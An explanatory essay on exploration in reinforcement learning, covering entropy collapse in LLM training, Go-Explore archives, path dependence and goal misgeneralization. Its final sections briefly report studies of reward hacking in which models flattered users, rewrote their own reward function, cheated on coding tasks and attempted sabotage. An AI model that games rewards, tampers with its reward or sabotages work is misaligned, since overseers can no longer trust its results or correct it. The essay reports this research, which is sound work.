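Cui and colleagues describe performance as "traded from policy entropy". *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (Jin, Gao and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training a model while holding its entropy near the starting level.

Before training, they measured the entropy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in maths, on 1,000 training questions. During training, they applied an entropy bonus whenever entropy was below that level. The weight of the bonus grew step by step while entropy stayed too low and shrank once entropy had recovered.

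Entropy fell sharply at first, then rose again and fluctuated around the target. Meanwhile, accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong school students, kept rising. In the run without the bonus, accuracy rose quickly, levelled off early and ended lower. The model therefore didn't have to lose entropy to improve, and doing so probably held it back.

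Jin and colleagues also compared entropy with scores on seven benchmarks while training a model only on maths. Under the formula, the score always rises as entropy falls, so the rank correlation should be −1. It was −0.89 on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, but between −0.15 and +0.09 on four maths benchmarks, +0.42 on a fifth, AIME 2024, and +0.63 on a test of following instructions.

The two sets of results are compatible if the formula describes training without entropy control rather than a limit on what a model can reach. The theory of Li and colleagues (2026) supports this reading because, in their analysis, the change in entropy depends on which answers enter the update, so a designer can select answers that keep entropy up while the model continues to improve.

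Jin and colleagues identified several ordinary training choices that affect the collapse. Under standard settings, updating the model more often on the same batch of answers made entropy fall faster. This raised rewards on the training questions but improved accuracy on related test questions by less than one percentage point. Less varied training questions also led to lower entropy. A model trained on about 600 questions scored about as well as one trained on 17,000.

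### Limiting the updates

An ordinary entropy bonus is hard to use with language models. Cui and colleagues found it ineffective, and Jin and colleagues note that a large weight makes entropy rise rapidly while a small one has no effect. A bonus that applies to every token also encourages variety where there should be none, such as in the middle of a word. If it raised the chance of a nonsensical token to 0.1% at each step, about 63% of 1,000-token answers would contain at least one.

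Most alternatives therefore change which tokens or answers the model learns from. PPO and GRPO normally stop an update once it has changed a token's probability by 20%. A token at 1% can rise only to about 1.2% per batch, while one at 80% can rise to 96%. Clip-Higher raises the upper limit, typically to 28%, so that unlikely tokens that led to correct answers can gain probability faster. In Jin and colleagues' experiments, this change alone prevented the collapse and increased entropy.

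Cui and colleagues proposed two methods that target the few tokens most responsible for the fall in entropy, which have both a high probability and a high advantage. Clip-Cov leaves a small share of these tokens out of the update. KL-Cov keeps them but penalizes changes to their probabilities.

Li and colleagues' method, Entrocraft, filters whole answers. It discards those with positive advantages when entropy is below a target range, and those with negative advantages when entropy is above it. In their experiments, a fixed target became unstable after about 200,000 training samples. They attribute this to a shortage of wrong answers, which left too few samples to raise entropy. A target that declined steadily from about 0.6 to 0.2 worked best.

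Cui and colleagues published their results with verl's *Recipe* (2025), a guide for an open-source training library. The table shows these results alongside those of Li and colleagues, all as percentages. The first three columns are simple averages of the published benchmark scores, and some of these averages differ slightly from those printed in the sources. The models and benchmarks differ, so only scores within a column are comparable.

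| Method | Qwen2.5-7B, seven benchmarks | Qwen2.5-32B, seven benchmarks | Qwen3-4B, three benchmarks | Qwen3-4B, AIME 2025 after 100,000 samples | Qwen3-4B, AIME 2025 after 400,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 39.1 | 45.2 | 47.2 | 9.9 | 9.4 |
| Clip-Higher | 39.8 | 46.5 | 47.4 | 9.6 | 13.6 |
| Clip-Cov | 41.7 | 50.6 | 48.2 | 10.9 | 15.0 |
| KL-Cov | 41.1 | 51.6 | not tested | not tested | not tested |
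| Entrocraft | not tested | not tested | 53.0 | 13.1 | 16.2 |

Clip-Cov's gains were smaller in the independent test than in its developers' test. The methods differed most with long training. Plain GRPO did not improve on AIME 2025 between 100,000 and 400,000 samples, while the other methods kept improving. Clip-Cov improved steadily on AIME, but its score on MATH-500, another maths benchmark, fell from 79.7% to 77.5% in the last quarter of training. Li and colleagues attribute this drop to an uncontrolled rise in entropy.

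AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so each one is worth 3.3 percentage points. Differences of a point or two between methods therefore mean little, but the gap between plain GRPO and the other methods is larger.

Wang and colleagues restricted learning to the tokens where the model's prediction was least certain. They first measured the entropy of more than a million tokens that Qwen3-8B had written in answer to AIME questions. About half had an entropy below 0.01, so the model gave almost all the probability to one token. Only 20% had an entropy above 0.672, about that of a 60/40 choice between two tokens. Words such as "however", "since" and "suppose", which often determine how an argument continues, had some of the highest average entropies.

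Next, they changed how randomly the model chose its tokens. More randomness at the uncertain tokens improved its answers, while more randomness at the others could produce nonsense.

For training, they started with an extended version of GRPO that includes Clip-Higher, and updated the model only on the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy. The effect grew with model size:

- **Qwen3-32B** gained 7.7 points on AIME 2024, reaching 63.5%, and 11 points on AIME 2025, reaching 56.7%.
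- **Qwen3-14B** gained about 5 points on each.
- **Qwen3-8B** performed about the same as with full updates.

Learning only from the other 80% of tokens led to much worse results. Using the top 10% or 50% also gave worse results and lower entropy than using the top 20%.

Training mostly left the model uncertain in the same places. At the end of training, about 87% of the positions where Qwen3-14B was most uncertain were also among the most uncertain for the starting model. The method therefore seems to improve the model's choices at positions where it was already uncertain, and there is less evidence that it creates new ones.

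*Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) also uses uncertainty as a guide but trains on all tokens. It adds an entropy term to the advantage, so the model learns more from choices it made while uncertain. The update doesn't directly increase the entropy term, which keeps the model from raising its advantage simply by becoming less certain.

Other researchers use a pass@K objective, which counts the model as successful if at least one of K answers is correct. Nishimori and colleagues list several such objectives from 2025 and 2026 as relatives of ReMax, their own best-of-M objective. The pass@K score is 1 − (1 − p)^K, where p here is the probability of a correct answer. This is the same formula as ReMax with certain rewards. With K = 4, its slope is 3.4 at p = 5% but only 0.004 at p = 90%, whereas the ordinary objective has a slope of 1 everywhere.

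Training therefore focuses on questions the model rarely solves and gives little weight to those it nearly always solves. Unlike ReMax, these objectives usually treat the reward as fixed and known, so they don't favor answers whose value is uncertain.

### Bonuses for rare answers

Song and colleagues studied how much of the space of possible answers a model covers during training. If the model writes 16 answers to each question in every pass through the data, ten passes give 160 answers per question. They compared the answers from training with the same number drawn from the model before this training. They tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-7B-Base on an easy and a medium set of maths questions.

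During training, the model at first solved questions faster than the starting model, but it later fell behind. By the end, it had solved fewer of the training questions than the starting model did with the same number of attempts.

The model also gave fewer different answers than the starting model did to questions it had never solved. GRPO makes no update on these questions, because all their answers are wrong and so have an advantage of zero. The loss of variety must therefore have come from what the model learned on the questions it did solve.

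Song and colleagues' remedy is a bonus for rare final answers. Counting every possible text would be hopeless, but they found that the starting model gave fewer than 50 different final answers per question on average. The bonus is

b = min(1, 1/√N),

where N is the number of times the model has given that answer to that question. This is the count-based intrinsic reward from Atari, except that it applies only to the end of an episode.

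The plain bonus helped the model solve more training questions but did not consistently improve test scores. Song and colleagues suspect that the model wasted effort repeating wrong answers. An agent in a game may need to visit a state many times to learn its value, but a single check shows whether a maths answer is right, so the model learns nothing by repeating a wrong one.

They therefore subtracted a constant from the bonus. With a constant of 0.5, the bonus is positive for answers the model has given fewer than four times and negative for those it has given more than four times. Another version penalises repeated answers within the same group, which encourages the trained model to vary its answers at test time. Neither the bonus nor the penalty applies when all the answers in a group are correct, because the model would otherwise learn to avoid correct answers. They also left the final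 answer out of the update, so that the model could not earn bonuses just by changing the last number.

On four maths benchmarks, with three runs per method, both versions beat plain GRPO on nearly every measure throughout training. The measures ranged from accuracy on one attempt to the chance of at least one success in 32 attempts. With plain GRPO, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct did worse overall after 700 training steps than after 100.

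The method needs questions with short answers that a program can compare. Counting final outputs would not work for mathematical proofs or code, which can be correct in many ways. The bonus also doesn't guide the model through the steps of a solution. If a correct answer depends on an unusual early idea, the model still has to find that idea and complete the argument before it earns any reward.

### Branching from uncertain points

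Zheng and colleagues adapted Go-Explore's idea of returning before exploring. Their method, First Return, Entropy-Eliciting Explore (FR3E), works inside an answer:

1. Take a completed answer and measure the entropy at every token.
2. Select the few tokens with the highest entropy and cut the answer there.
3. Give the model the text up to each cut, and let it finish the answer several times.
4. Calculate the share of correct answers from each cut, and use these shares to adjust the update.

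The shares give feedback on individual passages, which an ordinary answer lacks. If 25% of the completions from one cut are correct and 75% of those from the next, the passage between the cuts probably helped. Before the update, FR3E multiplies the advantages of the later completions by exp(−(0.75 − 0.25)) ≈ 0.61. If the share had fallen from 75% to 25%, the factor would have been about 1.65. The model therefore learns less from stretches that already go well. Zheng and colleagues intend this to protect against premature convergence.

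Zheng and colleagues compared FR3E with GRPO plus Clip-Higher and a filter that drops uninformative questions. FR3E raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 34.1% to 40.2% for Qwen2.5-32B and from 22.7% to 25.2% for Qwen2.5-7B. The specialised Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 39.1% with both methods. Averaged over eight maths benchmarks, the gains were 3.1 points for Qwen2.5-32B, 3.0 for Qwen2.5-7B and 1.8 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The two methods used different amounts of computation per question, and Zheng and colleagues argue that an exact match is impossible because FR3E writes partial answers.

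The return step most closely resembles Go-Explore. Text is easy to restore because the beginning of an answer is the whole state, and the model only has to reread it. Each added token also leads to exactly one new state. The dispute over resets in Atari therefore matters little here, since a developer can restart a language model from any point in its text, during or after training.

Go-Explore's archive grows throughout the search and keeps every cell available, while FR3E has no such archive and takes its branching points from recent answers. Go-Explore is more likely to select states it has rarely seen, whereas FR3E is more likely to select points where the model is unsure, regardless of how often it has been there.

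The two methods also use entropy differently. In policy-based Go-Explore, Ecoffet and colleagues increase the policy's entropy when it has explored for 50 steps without finding a new cell. FR3E uses the model's existing entropy to decide where to branch, without changing it.

If a model is confidently wrong at the decisive step, the entropy there is low and FR3E is unlikely to branch at it. FR3E also gives no help on the hardest questions, where rewards are sparsest, because its filter drops a question when all the sampled answers are wrong. Go-Explore's archive was built for that situation, because it can save partial progress long before the first reward.

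### Detachment and derailment in language models

Premature convergence is the only one of the three failures that researchers have clearly shown in language models. The evidence is that entropy fell and scores plateaued early, while models went on improving in runs where researchers kept entropy higher.

Zheng and colleagues name two obstacles that match detachment and derailment: losing promising lines of search and being unable to return to productive ones. But their experiments measure accuracy, entropy and the consistency of answers, not whether a model found a promising line, lost it and failed to get back to it. For now, detachment and derailment are analogies for language models.

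Song and colleagues' results come closest to showing detachment. Training made some answers to questions the model had not solved harder to reach, much as training in one maze can overwrite the route into another. But those answers came from pretraining, and the model may not have produced them during training and then lost them. A direct test would record rare, partly successful answers during training and check later whether the model could still continue them.

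The closest result for derailment comes from Wang and colleagues, who found that randomness helped at uncertain tokens but could ruin the answer elsewhere. This fits the idea that exploratory noise can spoil a path the model knows. But most changes of wording in an argument are harmless, so a model can depart from an earlier solution and still be right. Researchers could measure derailment by giving a model part of a successful solution and comparing its success rate from there with its success rate from the start.

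### Archives at run time

An archive can also help an agent that isn't being trained. A language-model agent in a text adventure or on a website can keep trying the same few actions, or leave a promising place and never return. In 2024, Lu, Hu and Clune introduced Intelligent Go-Explore, which keeps an archive while the agent works on a task.

In Intelligent Go-Explore, a pretrained model replaces the hand-written rules for saving and selecting states. The model reads descriptions of the archived states and picks a promising one. The program restores that state, and the model chooses actions from there, then decides which of the new states are interesting enough to save.

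Lu, Hu and Clune tested Intelligent Go-Explore on tasks that require search, including a number puzzle, a grid world with written instructions and text adventures. It strongly outperformed classical graph search and reinforcement learning. It also succeeded on tasks where Reflexion, an agent that writes notes on its failures and tries again, failed completely.

A language model's judgement has an advantage over visit counts because it can draw on prior knowledge, such as what keys are for. But that judgement can be wrong. Go-Explore never gives a cell a weight of zero, so the search may still return to one that looks unpromising. If a language model's mistake keeps an essential state out of the archive, the search cannot return to that state until it happens to find it again. Detachment could therefore recur in tasks with deceptive clues.

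Intelligent Go-Explore also has to query a large model for each decision, which limits where it can be used. A typical exploration run on Atari contains far too many actions for this, so the method suits tasks where a few well-chosen steps make a difference.

Go-Browse (Gandhi and Neubig, 2025) applies a similar idea to websites. It keeps a list of the pages an agent has found. For each page, a language model proposes tasks that could start there, an agent attempts them, and any new pages join the list. Training a smaller model on the successful attempts improved its performance on WebArena, a set of tasks on realistic websites. Like Go-Explore, Go-Browse uses an archive to collect experience and then trains on it in a second stage.

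On the web, an agent can often return to an earlier page by opening its saved address. This reloads the page but doesn't undo actions such as placing an order or deleting a message, so on a live website the agent can't safely assume that every saved address will restore the earlier state.

Unlike Intelligent Go-Explore, Rudakov, Shock and Cowley's program uses no language model. It plays ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small interactive games that come without instructions. The program records each screen as a point in a graph and each action as a link between two points. It picks out the objects on the screen and tries the most noticeable ones first. When nothing is left to try in the current state, it takes the shortest known path to a state with untested actions.

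In the benchmark's 2025 preview, this program did better than the language-model agents of the time. Those models have long been replaced, so the comparison is weak evidence about current ones. It does show that, in small deterministic games, a program can make up for not understanding the rules by keeping a complete record of untried actions. The method depends on recognising when two screens show the same state, and a move counter in the corner would make every screen look new.

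## How early discoveries shape the final strategy

Rudakov, Shock and Cowley's program can keep a complete record of untried actions because its games are small. In a larger task, an algorithm has to neglect most of the alternatives, and its early discoveries can influence which ones. In *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022), AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger described two extremes of path-dependence in training. At the high extreme, runs of the same procedure can end in very different models because of what happened along the way, while at the low extreme they end in much the same model whatever happened early on.

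A run is path dependent if it would have ended with a different strategy had it found something else first. An early discovery that remains in the final strategy is not enough to show this, because it may be the best strategy available.

### Three ways a find can become permanent

In the simplest case, an early discovery shapes the final strategy because the policy stops trying alternatives. In the two-route example, an agent that finds route A first may never take route B. The network could still learn route B, so a few forced visits might be enough to change the outcome.

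An agent can also forget how to reach an alternative it once knew. A saved copy of the old network would help then, but more randomness wouldn't help much, because the agent would have to rediscover a long route by chance. Ecoffet and colleagues (2019) saved copies of the network during robustification and kept the best, because training could diverge after it had found a good solution.

Finally, a new solution can overwrite a stored one. An archive like Go-Explore's keeps only one route per cell, so a new route that ranks higher under the replacement rule deletes the old one. If the old route turns out to be better, the search has to find it again, even though no policy stopped exploring and no network forgot anything.

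### Shared histories in an archive

Go-Explore's archive largely prevents neglect and forgetting during the search, but it depends on overwriting. Each new entry is a stored route plus up to 100 new actions, so it inherits any detours in that route.

Ecoffet and colleagues (2021) saw the effect when they selected demonstrations for robustification. Within a single run on an Atari game, the high-scoring trajectories tended to share most of their actions. Ten demonstrations from one run would have been nearly identical, so they took one from each of ten runs.

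A small early advantage can produce this result. Suppose a search finds two routes to a door with equal scores, and one is a few steps shorter. The archive keeps the shorter route, and every later run that starts at the door begins with it. When such a run reaches a known cell beyond the door, it usually has the same score as the stored route and fewer actions, so it replaces that route. After enough replacements, almost every stored route beyond the door begins with the same path to it.

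In the robot-arm task, by contrast, trajectories varied so much that ten demonstrations could come from one run. To choose them, Ecoffet and colleagues started with the shortest successful trajectory and repeatedly added the one that differed most, on average, from those already chosen. The difference between two trajectories was the share of steps at which their actions differed, counted over the length of the shorter one. For example, if trajectories of 100 and 120 actions match for the first 30 steps and differ at every step after that, the difference is 70/100 = 0.7.

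This measures common ancestry because the robot's actions are continuous numbers. Two trajectories found independently almost never contain exactly the same action at the same step, so any match means that they branched from the same stored route. The robot's trajectories may have shared less because its task is short. They need to branch only a few times before they succeed, while a long Atari trajectory passes through many overwritten cells.

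### The treasure-room bug

Each level of Montezuma's Revenge ends in a treasure room, and the game normally moves the player on to the next level after some time. In 2019, Go-Explore found a little-known bug called the "treasure room curse". After a particular sequence of actions, the player can stay in the room indefinitely while gems worth 1,000 points each keep appearing. With image cells, 57 runs completed level 1, and in 51 of them the run's highest-scoring trajectory exploited the bug.

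Gems can easily earn more points than real progress. The 2019 demonstrations that ended with the completion of level 3 scored at most 51,900 points, so 52 extra gems are worth more than three whole levels. The replacement rule can also preserve the exploit. A state with more gems has a higher score, so it replaces the state stored for the same cell, even if the player could have reached level 2 from the old state but not from the new one.

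However, these runs are poor evidence of path dependence. They began separately and found things in different orders, yet nine in ten ended with the same exploit. The more likely cause is the score, which favours the bug whatever a run finds first. This is known as reward hacking, where an agent earns a high reward through behaviour that the designers did not intend.

Before choosing demonstrations, Ecoffet and colleagues filtered out trajectories that triggered the bug. The runs with hand-made cells spent less time on it because their selection rule gave priority to cells on the highest level reached so far. Both remedies required a person to decide that completing levels mattered more than collecting points.

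### The busy highway

Overwriting does the most damage when the rule for comparing routes ignores something that matters later. Ecoffet and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical robot that has to cross a busy highway. The cars behave differently in every episode, so no policy can reliably cross through traffic. An overpass some distance away is safe but makes the route longer.

During the exploration phase the simulator is deterministic, so the cars repeat their movements whenever the search reloads a state. Suppose the highway has four lanes and a random attempt gets the robot across a lane one time in five. The archive saves the robot's position after each lane, so the search needs about five attempts per lane, or 20 in all. In real traffic, the robot would have to cross all four lanes in a single attempt, with a one-in-five chance at each, and would succeed about once in 625 attempts.

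The direct crossing and the overpass lead to the same cell with the same score, but the direct crossing takes fewer actions. The archive therefore keeps the direct crossing, which succeeded by luck, and deletes the safe overpass route. Robustification then has to train a policy on demonstrations that no policy can reproduce reliably.

Taking demonstrations from ten separate runs would not solve this, because every run uses the same rule and would delete the overpass. Separate runs help with accidents that differ from run to run.

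Ecoffet and colleagues (2019) suggest giving robustification more demonstrations, or even every trajectory the search has gathered, so that it could fall back on the overpass. They warn that if too much of this experience depends on lucky crossings, learning from it may be less efficient than learning from scratch.

"First return, then explore" (2021) suggests two other ways to avoid risky shortcuts. Policy-based Go-Explore has to return to each lane in new traffic, so it would probably never make steady progress across the highway. It could also record its success rate in reaching each cell, and replace a long route with a short one only once it can follow the short one reliably. The version that reloads states could run the search many times with different random seeds, treat routes that pass through the same cells in the same order as one solution, and estimate how often that solution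 works.

Ecoffet and colleagues did not test these ideas and report that unrepeatable luck was not a major obstacle in their own experiments. The highway example therefore shows a possible flaw in the replacement rule, but not how often that flaw matters. Gravitar, where the policies scored far below the stored trajectories, may be a mild case of this problem.

### Sacrificed lives

In policy-based Go-Explore, a shortcut later caused problems. Montezuma's Revenge has no penalty for losing a life, so the agent sacrificed lives to get past hazards or return to a room's entrance. It then often reached the treasure room on its last life, where a bug in the emulator stopped it.

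Losing a life helped the agent within seconds but hurt it at the end of the level. With this agent's discount factor of 0.99, a reward 1,000 steps away counts for about 0.004% of its value. Training therefore had almost no signal connecting an early death with a blocked exit.

Ending each episode at the first death removed the option, so the experiment doesn't show whether the agent would have unlearned the habit with more training. The habit also wasn't a mistake under the original game's rules, because the emulator caused the block. In the 2019 experiments, exploration episodes already ended when the agent lost a life, partly because this made it easier to track the player's room from the screen. This design choice meant that the search could never have found the shortcut.

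### How later search and training undo early finds

Go-Explore's search can also move beyond its early discoveries. Every cell in the archive keeps some chance of selection, so the search can always return to a neglected one. Overwriting removes bad routes as well as good ones. In the robot-arm task, Go-Explore found successful trajectories quickly, but Ecoffet and colleagues found it useful to keep searching because the successful trajectories became shorter, which made them easier to robustify.

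Robustification can remove flaws that the archive leaves in a demonstration, because the policy doesn't have to copy the demonstration exactly and discounting favours faster routes. With the discount factor of 0.999 used in the 2021 Atari experiments, leaving out a 50-step detour into a dead end increases the discounted value of all later rewards by about 5% (1/0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 1.05). Ecoffet and colleagues observed that training eliminated such unnecessary actions.

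The researchers contrast this with agents that learn from intrinsic reward throughout. In videos, these agents jump constantly, apparently to touch places they can reach only by jumping, or turn off to explore dead ends. These habits may persist only because the bonus still rewards them, and the researchers suggest a final phase of training on the game's own reward alone.

The final 2021 policies also outscored the exploration phase on seven of the eleven games. Policy-based Go-Explore kept practising returns to cells throughout the archive instead of committing to its best finds, and at test time it could usually still reach the highest-scoring cell.

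These corrections are easiest when the better behaviour is close to the old one. During robustification, a policy mostly gains experience near the stored routes, so it can drop a detour or improve a jump. But in the highway example, it would need to find the overpass, which is some distance from every state on the direct crossing.

### From rewarded behaviour to what a system pursues

If early finds shape what an agent does, they might also shape what a more capable system tries to achieve. Alex Turner (2022) argues for this in *Reward is not the optimization target*. Turner claims that, contrary to a common assumption, reinforcement learning will not usually produce a system that seeks reward for its own sake, meaning one that reliably chooses reward without a completed task over a completed task without reward.

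His reason is that reward changes the network so that certain actions become more likely in certain situations, rather than entering the system as something to want. He writes that reward "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent". The result depends on what the system was doing, and what it was responding to, when the reward arrived.

In one of his examples, a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a can. Each press strengthens whatever helped the robot recognise trash and carry it to the can. If the robot later learns that the button has this effect, it still has no reason to press the button, because its training never reinforced seeking it. It may even have a reason not to, since pressing the button would train it to press buttons instead of putting away trash. By the same logic, a model that could foresee how training would change it might deliberately avoid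 exploring.

Turner therefore expects a system to settle on something that accompanied reward earlier in its training, before it could come to value reward itself. His argument depends on incomplete exploration. Theorems that promise convergence to the highest-reward policy generally require the learner to try every relevant action often enough, or to already know the consequences. Turner points out that people who learned this way would travel across the world to take a sufficiently rewarding drug. Nobody tries every action, and an AI system that did would soon destroy itself.

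Turner also considers a robot that hits the button by accident while exploring early in training. The reward would then make the robot more likely to press the button again. Turner would keep the button out of reach until the system can predict what pressing it would do. He thus accepts that the same system with the same reward could come to pursue different things, depending on what it discovers first.

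Turner acknowledges that the argument covers only policy-gradient methods that don't use a model of the environment, such as PPO, and that he had not yet analysed how pretraining a language model changes the starting point. He also corrected an early version's claim that reward reinforces the computations that came before it, which isn't true of policy gradients in general. He is not certain that ordinary words such as "trash-seeking" describe what changes inside a network.

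Others dispute how far it applies. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a forum request for proofs or experiments on the point, reports a reply by the writer Gwern that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. The algorithm matters because an agent that plans with a learned model of rewards chooses whichever action the model predicts will earn the most. It could therefore switch to an action it had never taken as soon as the model rated that action highly. Early discoveries would still affect what the model had learned, but they would influence the agent's behaviour less.

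### Strategies and goals

The Go-Explore trajectory that exploits the treasure-room bug is a list of button presses that would continue unchanged if the gems disappeared. It is a strategy, not a goal, so the Go-Explore cases don't show that early discoveries create goals.

*Two notions of a goal* distinguishes a target state, which an agent acts to bring about, from a success metric, which a learning process uses to judge behaviour. In Go-Explore's exploration phase, the score is only a success metric, and no agent pursues anything. The policy-based version has target states, but the algorithm supplies them, and the same network tries to reach whichever cell it is given. The network learned to sacrifice lives as a way to reach the next cell.

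*Two notions of a goal* notes that once an agent's training has ended, it only chooses actions, while a continual learner, such as a person, also keeps learning from feedback. A strategy that survives until the end of training therefore stays until someone retrains the network, whereas a continual learner may still replace its strategy.

To find out what a policy pursues, researchers have to separate things that always occurred together in training. Langosco, Koch and colleagues did this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) by training an agent on CoinRun, a platform game that rewards the player for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent often ran past it to the end, still avoiding obstacles skilfully.

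This result resembles premature convergence but has a different cause. The agent had ample experience and earned high rewards, but "go to the coin" and "go to the end" earned the same reward in every training level, so the agent could not have told them apart however much it explored. When the researchers placed the coin at random in a small share of the training levels, the agents went to the wrong place less often.

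In the two-route example, by contrast, a single visit to B would have revealed the missing information. An agent that never visits B needs more exploration, while the CoinRun agent needs a different set of levels. The two problems can combine, because an agent that always takes route A gathers only experience in which taking that route and earning points always go together. Its data is then ambiguous even if the environment isn't.

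### Experiments that vary early experience

Another weakness of the Go-Explore cases is that they are observational. Nobody gave some runs one early discovery and other runs a different one, then compared the results. Differences between random seeds are a symptom of path dependence, but they don't show what caused them, because a seed affects the network's starting values and the game's randomness as well as the order of discoveries. On Private Eye, for example, four of five robustification runs reliably reached the highest possible score and one did not.

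McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) narrowed the possible causes in a supervised task. They trained 100 copies of the language model BERT to judge whether one sentence implies another, varying only the order of the training examples and the starting values of the last layer. All the copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on ordinary test questions. On one type of harder question, such as whether "the doctor visited the lawyer" implies "the lawyer visited the doctor", accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%. The copies had learned different rules that led to similar scores on the ordinary test. But since both the order and the starting values changed, we can't tell from this experiment how much the order mattered.

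In the 2019 Go-Explore experiments, Ecoffet and colleagues came close to running a controlled trial when they randomly divided the demonstrations for Montezuma's Revenge into five groups and trained one policy on each. One policy completed level 2 in every test, although only one exploration run had completed that level. If that run's demonstration was in the successful policy's group, a single discovery may explain the difference between the policies. Because the groups were random, comparing their contents would be informative, though with only five policies the result could still be luck.

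Mei and colleagues (2020) swapped the initial probabilities of two actions in a simple decision problem. Because they used exact gradients, the worse action's early advantage delayed convergence to the best strategy but couldn't prevent it.

In *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues tested the effect of early experience in a larger task, where an agent learns to make a simulated four-legged robot run. They updated the agent's networks 100,000 times on its first 100 steps of experience, and it then failed to learn the task even after hundreds of thousands of new steps. In a related test, a new agent learned quickly from data that a failing agent had collected, so the failure came from the old network, not the data. Periodically resetting the network's last layers while keeping the stored experience improved results on several benchmarks.

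This is strong evidence that early experience can do lasting damage. However, the network had fitted its first data so closely that it could hardly learn from later data, which is a different problem from neglect, forgetting or overwriting. The experiment also used an extreme amount of early training, and it measured the agent's score, not which of several workable strategies the agent ended up with.

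Two experiments on language models come closer to Turner's argument, since they changed what training rewarded and then looked at behaviour elsewhere. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues trained models on a series of exploitable tasks, beginning with mild cases such as flattering the user. The trained models occasionally rewrote their own reward function in a new task. Retraining them not to exploit the early tasks reduced this behaviour but did not eliminate it.

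*Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright et al., 2025) studies models that learned to cheat on programming tasks. These models also misbehaved in other ways, including attempting sabotage. When the training instructions presented the cheating as acceptable, the models still learned to cheat, but the other misbehaviour largely disappeared. This supports Turner's view that a reward's effect depends on its context. It also means that knowing which behaviour earned a reward is not enough to predict what a model will do elsewhere.

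Neither experiment varied the order of discoveries while holding everything else fixed. A direct test could use a task with two solutions that earn equal rewards in training. Researchers would start half of the runs with experience of one solution and half with the other, then train them all with the same algorithm and budget. After comparing the final strategies, they would change the task so that only one solution still earned a reward. A policy that kept using its original solution would have learned a fixed habit, while one that switched without further training would be responding to what the two solutions had in common.
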